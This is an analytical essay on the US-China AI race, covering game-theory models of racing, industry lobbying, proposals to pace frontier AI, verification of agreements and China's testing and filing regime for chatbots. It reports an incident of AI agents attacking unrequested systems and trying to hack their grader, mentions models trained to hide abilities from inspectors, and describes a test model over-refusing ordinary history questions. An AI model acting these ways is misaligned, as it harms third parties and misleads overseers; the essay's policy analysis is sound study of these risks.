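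Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute these leads to factories, huge investments and practical know-how that is hard to copy, whereas AI research spreads through papers, public services and hiring. But frontier AI also depends on huge investments and scarce chips. Dmitri Alperovitch, who founded the Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a congressional hearing that computing power is the most important single input to winning, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. If he is right, the American lead may be more durable than Arbel and Tokson expect. That would weaken their critique, but also the case against safety rules, since a duty to test models or report accidents takes few chips away from American companies.

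Self-improving AI is a more serious problem for the *Lawfare* critique, because it could turn a lead of a few months into a huge advantage even in a race with no finish line. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, because each further gain in performance has required multiplying computing power, and because electricity and hardware will eventually limit growth. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and think the early stages of self-reinforcing progress may already be visible, given how much AI developers now rely on AI coding agents.

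Arbel and Tokson's second answer for this case is that nobody should build superintelligence before knowing how to control it. This is a good reason for both countries to hold back but a weaker one for either to do so alone, so they also mention international agreements and *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development.

### How weak rules can endanger security

Some rules might protect the American lead. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI models sit in private companies' networked data centers, which are easier to break into than the government facilities that hold nuclear secrets. They judge that the companies' defenses are often inadequate against skilled state hackers, and that pressure to move fast makes this worse. A company also has too little reason to spend on security, because a theft that helps China's military harms the whole country, not just the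 company's shareholders.

Suppose that the United States leads by *L* months, that China has a probability *q* of stealing the leading model, and that a theft erases the lead. The expected lead is then (1 − *q*)*L*. A security rule that delays American developers by *d* months and lowers the probability of theft to *r* changes the expected lead to (1 − *r*)(*L* − *d*). If the lead is six months, and a one-month delay cuts the chance of theft from 50 percent to 20 percent, the expected lead rises from three months to four. If the lead is two months, the same rule reduces the expected lead from 1 month to 0.8. This rule helps only when the lead is longer than about 2.7 months, so a country with a very small lead needs security rules that cause very little delay. The simplest rules, such as limiting which employees can copy a model, might cause almost none.

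Criminal misuse is another danger. Cheap models already help people write malware and convincing fraudulent emails, and Abiri expects later ones to help more people make biological weapons. Testing models before release, screening orders for synthetic DNA and holding companies liable for foreseeable harm could all reduce these risks. Testing and liability would not stop someone who runs a foreign open-weight model, but DNA screening would still catch some of those people when they tried to buy materials.

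Sunstein himself raises the best objection to such rules, which is that a rule intended to prevent AI cyberattacks might also stifle AI that defends against them. He says this "might be very bad". Defenders would obey the rule while foreign attackers ignored it. A ban on training models with strong hacking abilities would fully expose defenders to this problem. Delaying only the public release would expose them less, provided that hospitals, banks and software companies could use the model in the meantime to find and fix their security weaknesses. The voluntary federal testing set up in June 2026 already allows for early access by trusted partners.

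Accidents can also set an industry back, as the newsletter Navigating AI Risks argued in 2023 using the example of Japan's Fukushima nuclear disaster. An independent commission found that the disaster's causes were foreseeable and that the plant's operator had not met basic safety requirements. The public backlash devastated Japan's nuclear industry, so tighter enforcement beforehand might have helped the industry as well as the people nearby. As an example of regulation that did help an industry, the newsletter cites a 1974 law that limited what American credit card holders owed after fraud. People trusted cards more, and the payment companies, which now had to bear the losses, became early commercial users of neural networks to detect suspicious purchases.

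The same newsletter warned that applying uniform rules to small and large models could stifle harmless work. In 2023 it also argued that America's lead was large enough to leave time for safety rules, an assumption that has held up poorly. Abiri argues nearly the reverse, that the lead disappears too quickly to be worth giving up safety rules for. The two arguments reach the same conclusion from opposite claims about the lead, so a critic of the race argument can't use both. If the lead is two or three months, Abiri's argument is the one to rely on.

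Racing may also change what officials consider an acceptable risk. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI more widely, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson fear that commanders under such pressure will hand decisions to AI that they can't properly supervise. Hegseth could be right about some systems, such as software that schedules repairs, but badly wrong about weapons.

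Governments can also encourage safety without ordering anyone to slow down. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a tax credit that would make AI safety research profitable without making work on capabilities unprofitable. The paper also proposes taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers, so the plan would still penalize some companies, and someone would have to decide which ones were unsafe.

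### Who gains from the race story

Companies were warning about China to fight regulation years before ChatGPT came out. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, a photographer captured notes that prepared him to answer any proposal to break up Facebook by saying it would strengthen Chinese companies. *US-China AI Race* (2023), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, collects many such cases. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper claiming that antitrust bills in the House threatened national security. Twelve former defense officials then made similar claims in a letter. *Politico* later found that all twelve had ties to organizations linked to or funded by large technology companies.

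The campaign later turned to AI. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft put Meta's spending on the group at over $85 million. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China.

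Fear of China also brings in business. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power, soon started a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with *Transformer*'s writer on the history of these campaigns, as saying that the story about China increasingly serves to justify policies that favor AI companies over the rest of society.

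None of this refutes the race argument. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, and the drug may still work. But a motive affects how much a statement counts as evidence. That depends on how likely the company would be to make the statement if it were true, compared with if it were false. If Meta would say that a rule helps China in either case, the statement gives listeners no reason to change their minds. They would have reason to believe the opposite only if companies were more likely to make the claim when it was false.

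The critics' affiliations deserve the same scrutiny. AI Now campaigns for tighter regulation and Abiri teaches at Peking University, though neither fact makes a benchmark score wrong. AI Now is more persuasive when it checks what companies said. Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior Facebook executive, warned in 2019 that China was not going to break up its own technology companies. Beijing later became much tougher on Alibaba and Tencent in antitrust cases. That undermines the suggestion that Chinese companies escape scrutiny, although it doesn't prove Sandberg wrong, because tougher enforcement is not a breakup.

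Corporate interest also explains only part of the race story's success. Abiri thinks that many policymakers sincerely want security and are prone to *zero-sum bias*, the tendency to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. And not all companies gain from talk of a race. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how export controls, which the government justifies by the same rivalry, closed a huge market to American chip and data center companies and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. AI developers may also lose. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that treating AI as a matter of national security encourages the government to review and even license American models, which most of these developers were trying to prevent.

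## The case for slowing down by agreement or within a secured lead

Some people who take the rivalry with China seriously still want frontier AI to develop more slowly. They think the United States can safely slow down if China does the same, or if America first builds a lead and then uses part of it to work on safety. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, the blogger josefely (2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. But josefely also warns that a slowdown would fail if only one country took part. A simple game-theory model shows when that is likely.

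### Racing and holding back as a game

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. The winner gains 10 points and the other country loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one races, it wins. If both hold back, they share the benefits of slower progress and gain 4 points each. If either country races, there is also some risk of a disaster, such as losing control of an AI, that would take 100 points from each.

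If the United States races alone and the risk of disaster is 2 percent, it has a 98 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 2 percent chance of losing 100, for an average of 7.8. These are the American payoffs at two levels of risk, and China faces the same choices:

| United States | China | Payoff at 2% risk | Payoff at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | 7.8 | −1 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 4 | 4 |
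| Races | Races | −2 | −10 |
| Holds back | Races | −11.8 | −19 |

At 2 percent risk, the United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get −2, when each could have had 4 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

At a 10 percent risk of disaster, racing against a China that holds back is worth −1 to the United States, so it does better by holding back too. But if China races, the United States still does better by racing, because holding back would lose the contest without preventing the disaster. Each country's best choice is now to match the other, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to hold back. With these payoffs, matching becomes the best choice at a risk of about 5.5 percent.

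The greater the danger, the less trust is required. At 10 percent risk, the United States should hold back if it is more than 64 percent confident that China will too. At 20 percent risk, it needs to be only 33 percent confident.

If inspectors have an even chance of catching a cheater early enough for the other country to start racing again on equal terms, the confidence required at a 10 percent risk of disaster falls from 64 percent to 32 percent. Inspection can make an agreement work even when the risk of disaster is only 2 percent. Successful cheating is then worth 7.8 and failed cheating −2, so a 39 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating worth less than complying.

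The numbers are invented, but they show why two people who agree about China's intentions can recommend opposite policies if one puts the risk of disaster at 1 percent and the other at 20. The two governments might also disagree about the risk. If Washington believes it is 10 percent and Beijing believes it is 2 percent, China will race. Washington would have to persuade Beijing that the danger is real, because proving its own good faith wouldn't solve the problem.

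The game also assumes that one country racing is as dangerous as two. A country with no rival close behind might be more careful. If one country racing carried half the risk of both racing, the United States should hold back even when China races, as long as the risk of both racing is above 18 percent.

### How a lead can pay for safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a better-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which is 0 if a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and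 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the leader took any more care, its rival would skimp on safety just enough to overtake it. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity would cut the chance of disaster to 40 percent. This gives some support both to those who want America to secure a lead and to those who want better relations with China.

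Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams can make disaster more likely. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take desperate risks.

The model assumes that the first powerful AI ends the contest, which is a strong version of the premise that the lead lasts. It also assumes that all safety work slows development, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that teams can't make binding agreements. Some safety work probably slows development less than the model implies, since a developer that finds a serious fault early may avoid a longer delay later.

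### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 but now wants frontier AI to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

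Amodei still thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He believes an extra year or two of this work before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

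In the plan's first step, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

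Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Amodei says that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, probably because agreements among competitors can violate antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. The steps don't have to happen strictly in this order.

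In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to support the plan. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and give the government a way to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei still rejects a complete stop and wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while it negotiates with China.

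Under the proposal, the government could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*). In September Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers to block models that reach a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. Parekh calls the combination close to a license to train. It would go well beyond the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, because the government could act without finding an imminent risk. Amodei also wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

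Anthropic already applies a version of the speed limit to itself by waiting 14 days before it uses a frontier model to improve later ones. If each generation of models takes six months to build and involves one such wait, the rule slows progress by about 8 percent. If AI shortened the build time to two weeks, the same wait would halve the speed of progress. The rule therefore slows progress little now and would matter most during the kind of acceleration that worries Amodei. But if American companies waited and Chinese ones did not, the American companies would lose 70 days over five generations, which is most or all of a two- or three-month lead.

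OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay on the same day as Amodei's second. According to Parekh, they want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only after proving their safeguards work. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. They propose no role for government and no means of enforcement, so a company that lost patience could leave.

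### Does Anthropic want to stop the race while it is ahead?

Amodei's company, Anthropic, would benefit if everyone slowed down while it was leading. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself.

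Karpf's objection is a good reason to keep Anthropic from writing the rules, but a weaker reason to reject them. Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival companies, responded favorably to the September essay, which would be unlikely if pacing helped only Anthropic. All three companies could still gain from rules that kept new competitors out. The November proposal partly addresses this concern by giving the decisions to a government agency, though the agency would depend heavily on information from the companies.

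In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in AI models doesn't obviously bring military domination, since manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. And if AI became powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, Americans might not be able to control it either.

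Bauschard's criticism weakens the case for securing a lead but strengthens the case for restraint. In the two-country game, if winning were worth 5 and losing were worth minus 5, a 1 percent risk of disaster would be enough to make holding back the best American reply if China also held back.

### Chips and the terms of a deal

Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic argued in a pair of scenarios for 2028 that democracies could establish a commanding lead by tightening chip controls, disrupting distillation and adopting AI faster. If this works, American developers would have time to spend on safety.

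Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagrees about both chips and open models. In Taipei in May 2025, he called the export controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent, and that the controls had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster. Huang wants developers everywhere, including in China, to build on American chips, and he has praised Chinese open models for helping progress around the world.

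Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, so Huang's opposition is weak evidence that the controls fail. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported a similar consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. They have a motive too, since China would like the controls lifted. But the mechanism is plausible, because a company that can't buy the best foreign chips has to buy domestic ones, which gives domestic chipmakers the income to improve. The controls could slow Chinese AI for several years and leave China less dependent on American suppliers afterwards.

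Open models make it harder to control the pace of AI development, whoever is right about chips, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. An agreement would therefore need to cover the release of model weights, which would probably burden Chinese companies more than the leading American developers.

Chip controls may also make China less willing to enter any agreement. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI through the computing power it needs. He also criticizes the zero-sum belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins. Chinese officials who see controls justified in this way have reason to suspect a proposal to slow down is another attempt to keep China behind.

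In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to obtain a mutual agreement. In the two-country game, suppose that holding back together would lock in an American lead and so be worth −5 to China instead of 4. At a 10 percent risk of disaster, China would then prefer to race, which is worth −1. It would accept the deal only if it put the risk above about 14 percent, or if a trade penalty reduced its payoff from racing by more than 4.

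Threats, however, might convince Beijing that it needs to be independent of American trade as well as American chips. Washington could instead offer to relax the chip controls in return for inspections. That would make a deal fairer to China, but it would give up the lead that Amodei wants to protect. His call for both chip controls and coordination doesn't resolve this tension. The two can still coexist in a modest agreement, such as one to exchange warnings about accidents, because China wouldn't have to accept second place to join it.

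### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments have so far agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents, but not to slow down. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Asia Society reports that China announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while the United States issued no matching statement at the time.

Both sides issued written statements after Xi's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), mentions AI in the seventh of its eight items. It announces a communication channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

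The American and Chinese texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Neither text commits anyone to testing models, delaying them or letting inspectors in.

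The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* had urged the governments to discuss pacing in September. At the summit, Trump said he hesitated to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi, by contrast, said AI must develop under human control.

In a New York speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue came without a commitment to slow AI development. A week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after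 an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18 and 19. On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

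Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side has explained how it would work. If Bessent's description is accurate, the understanding is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also much vaguer, because "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or merely that an officer turned the system on.

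Even a vague promise not to automate nuclear decisions might be useful. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would encourage governments to automate them, and cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent. A country has its own reasons to keep control of its weapons, so keeping this promise would require less sacrifice than slowing AI development would.

### Who could carry out an agreement

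The split between expertise and authority in both governments hurt their previous attempt at an AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because America sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society rates the American team lower, saying it came from general diplomatic and security offices that had neither the technical capacity nor the authority to deal with frontier models. The dialogue did not continue after the change of US president. Tarun Chhabra, one of its American leaders, later testified to the Senate about chips on behalf of Anthropic.

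Bessent has the president's confidence, but he has a small staff and the Treasury has little experience with AI. The National Security Agency knows a great deal about AI and hacking, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for early talks with China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models, but its position is insecure. In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out Trump's order on voluntary testing.

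China has a similar difficulty. According to Asia Society, the security services, the military and a newer network of AI safety experts have some claim to a role in governing AI, alongside the agencies that already share that work. American testers who discovered a dangerous AI capability might therefore have nobody in Beijing to tell who could both understand the finding and act on it.

Nuclear and biological misuse might be easier to discuss than hacking, because neither government wants terrorists to get help from a chatbot. Since April 2024, America's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for such dangers in a top-secret setting. Cybersecurity is more sensitive because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and copying American models. Asia Society expects the work to produce several limited arrangements instead of a single treaty and to take at least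 one to two years, but Amodei has warned of serious danger within six to twelve months.

### Checking compliance

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to prepare to coordinate with other countries on the pace of automated AI research, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification would let the United States and China do this without naively trusting each other, as it did with nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong.

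Chips are easier to count. Inspectors could visit declared data centers and compare the chips there with sales records, while satellite images and electricity use would help reveal undeclared sites. To let inspectors also check what the chips were doing, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors could repeat parts of the run to check that the records matched the snapshots.

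Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden training run used 1 percent of a country's declared chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one chip from that run about 95 percent of the time. Sampling would miss a run on smuggled or secretly manufactured chips, which is one reason a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry would make verification harder.

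This creates a problem for Amodei's proposals. He now prefers limits on capability to limits on computing power. That makes sense within one country, because capability limits reward companies for improving their safeguards, but between rival countries a limit on computing power would be easier to check. To enforce a capability limit, inspectors would have to test the other country's most secret models, and a developer could train a model to hide its abilities. A limit on how fast AI improves itself might be even harder to verify, since AI agents doing research can use the same chips as agents serving customers.

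Embedded evaluators could see much of what chip inspectors miss, but neither government is likely to let the other's citizens work inside its leading AI companies. The Commerce Department would not even let foreign nationals use Fable 5. Each country could instead use its own evaluators and share their findings, though the other would have to trust them. Alternatively, both could accept a team from neutral countries.

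Inspectors would also have to be careful about what they reveal. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result suggests that telling each country exactly how far ahead or behind it is could encourage the one behind to take more risks. An inspection team could reduce this danger by reporting only whether each side had kept the agreement.

IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to start preparing verification measures and joint guidelines for rapid AI progress. Engineers could test inspection methods on ordinary data centers before the governments agreed on any limit, so this work wouldn't require either country to slow down first.

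## How China tests and approves AI services

David Sacks objected to American AI rules that Chinese developers don't have to match. Anyone weighing that objection needs to know what a Chinese developer must do before releasing a chatbot. The procedure is hard to describe exactly because officials worked out much of it in practice before anyone wrote it down.

Suppose a company in Beijing has trained a language model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot called Lantern. The company would start with a regulatory system that is older than ChatGPT.

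### The algorithm registry of 2022

Chinese agencies keep registries of many things, including construction projects, published books and the color of each car. Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), explains that most of them collect only basic facts for the government's records. The CAC added a registry for private companies' algorithms under its 2022 regulation of recommendation algorithms. Sheehan found two possible origins for the idea. The legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed a registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. Later, an expert whom the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms that city agencies use.

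Companies must file if their services have "public opinion properties" or the capacity to mobilize society. The wording is vague, and many companies were unsure whether it covered them. The first filings included search filters and an app that recommends parenting tips. A chatbot that discusses the news with anyone almost certainly qualifies.

The most detailed account of the procedure is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Under Article 24 of the regulation, a company has to file within ten working days of starting its service. Bit Wise infers from this deadline that the CAC first meant to record services that were already running, without requiring approval before they launched.

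On the form, the company gives its name, the type of algorithm, what the service does and where people will use it. The company also submits a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. Sheehan and Du (2022) studied the registry's user manual in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* and found that officials ask for more than they publish. Companies have to name each training dataset and its source, and state whether the algorithm processes biometric or other personal information. They upload the self-assessment as a PDF, which the public can't see.

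The public usually gets a single page of short answers. The social media company Weibo, for example, described its list of trending searches as the sum of three measures of popularity multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient", which told readers little they could not have guessed. Sheehan and Du found no sign that officials receive the code, and officials might not have been able to use it. At one meeting, employees of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to explain their algorithms to the CAC in metaphors.

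In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", an official category that largely overlaps with generative AI, extended the registry to companies that supply the technology to others. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its own app and once for the version it sells to businesses. Both filing requirements were still in force in April 2026, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of the rules by 解, 任 and 周 (2026) for the law firm Han Kun.

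For Lantern, this first filing would be fairly easy. Bit Wise's sources agreed that it is largely a formality.

### From the second filing to the launch

The CAC set up a second and much stricter procedure, the generative AI filing. The Interim Measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023, do not describe it. Article 17 of the Measures requires public-opinion services to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 regulation, and this seems to add nothing to the earlier requirements. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the generative AI filing. One of them said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

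The lawyers disagreed about how the second filing begins. Some said that the company applies, and others that it waits for the CAC to contact it after the first filing. By 2026, lawyers at the firm Fangda Partners described "dual filing" as a settled duty (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *China Trends and Developments*, 2026). They treat each part of a product separately. If Lantern also searches the web and ranks the results, the company files the search and ranking algorithms with the central CAC and takes the generative model to the provincial CAC, which in Beijing is the city's office.

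The second filing has five main attachments:

1. A security self-assessment report, which documents the company's own tests.
2. The service agreement that Lantern's users will accept.
3. The rules for labeling data, which tell the company's workers how to mark examples as acceptable or unacceptable when they prepare training data.
4. A list of keywords to block.
5. The set of questions the company used to test the model.

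TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, requires a company that does its own assessment to have the report signed by its legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for checking that it is lawful.

The company then creates accounts that let officials test Lantern before the public can use it. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had hired outside organizations to do this testing, though Bit Wise could not find out which ones. The CAC has not published what the testers ask. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected the tests to focus on content, above all whether the model would produce something politically unacceptable.

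If the officials are dissatisfied, the company trains the model further (*fine-tuning*) and the officials test it again, which can happen several times. Accounts differ on whether the provincial office does its own testing or just forwards the documents to the central CAC, and practice may vary by province. Either way, the filing is complete only when the central CAC accepts it.

Lantern can then open to the public. The company must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest regular notice on filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

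Officials stay in touch with the company after the launch, much as they do with social media platforms. The company must also reassess the model after an important update, although it can do this itself.

### What a model has to pass

The pass marks come from two documents. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, set out how companies should carry out the assessment they submit. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025, and keeps nearly all of the earlier numbers. Companies that have to pass the tests, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, helped draft the national standard.

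Both documents list the same 31 types of risk. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", including pornography, the promotion of terrorism and calls to overthrow the socialist system. Nine are forms of discrimination, and five are commercial wrongs such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets. Seven are harms to individuals, including defamation and invasion of privacy. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

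Before testing Lantern, the company compiles its own materials. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, with 200 or more for each of the eight political and moral risks and 100 or more for each type of discrimination. The company should update it every week. The main question bank should contain at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The company also needs 500 questions that Lantern should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse. It then draws samples from these materials and from its training data:

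| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

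The company has to check the 1,000 answers both by hand and with software. The 90 percent mark applies to the model's raw output, so a filter that deletes bad answers before they reach the user wouldn't help Lantern pass.

Lantern also could not pass by refusing to discuss politics, because the questions it should answer have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company therefore has to teach its model acceptable answers on these subjects, which is harder than teaching it to avoid them.

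Suppose Lantern's training data passes and the software checks agree with the manual checks. In the first test, 84 of the 1,000 answers are unacceptable, so 91.6 percent are acceptable and Lantern passes that part. But it refuses only 279 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 93 percent, and it fails because it needed to refuse 285.

The engineers train it to be more cautious. It now refuses 294 of those questions, or 98 percent, and only 40 of the 1,000 answers are unacceptable. However, it also refuses ordinary questions about Chinese history and geography. It fails again because it refuses 27 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 9 percent, and the limit is 15.

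Lantern passes after another round of training. Of its 1,000 answers, 62 are unacceptable, which leaves 93.8 percent acceptable. It refuses 288 of the questions it should refuse (96 percent) and 12 of those it should answer (4 percent).

These numbers leave the company some leeway because it writes the questions itself. The minimums for each type of risk add up to only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank, and the company could make the other 870 easy. A good score in the self-assessment is therefore weak evidence about a model unless officials ask harder questions of their own.

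A company that misses a mark is not automatically rejected. Under TC260-003, it could report that it met the requirements only partially, explain why, and say how it planned to meet the rest. The sizes of the keyword list and question banks were only recommendations, and missing them did not affect the overall result. The national standard puts the 90 percent mark in its main text but moves the refusal rates and the sizes of the lists to an appendix labeled "for reference". The CAC has to decide how much a shortfall matters.

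It is unclear how closely companies follow these documents. In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, CSET, a Georgetown University research center that translates Chinese policy documents, doubts that companies rushing out new models will heed all of the guidelines. That doubt is more reasonable for internal record-keeping than for the models' answers, which officials can check themselves.

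### The shorter route for apps

Most companies that want to offer an AI product don't train a model. Another company whose homework helper sends every question to Lantern can use a lighter procedure called registration. Registration is open to apps that directly call a model whose generative AI filing is already complete. The local CAC office handles it, and the app then displays either its own number or the underlying model's.

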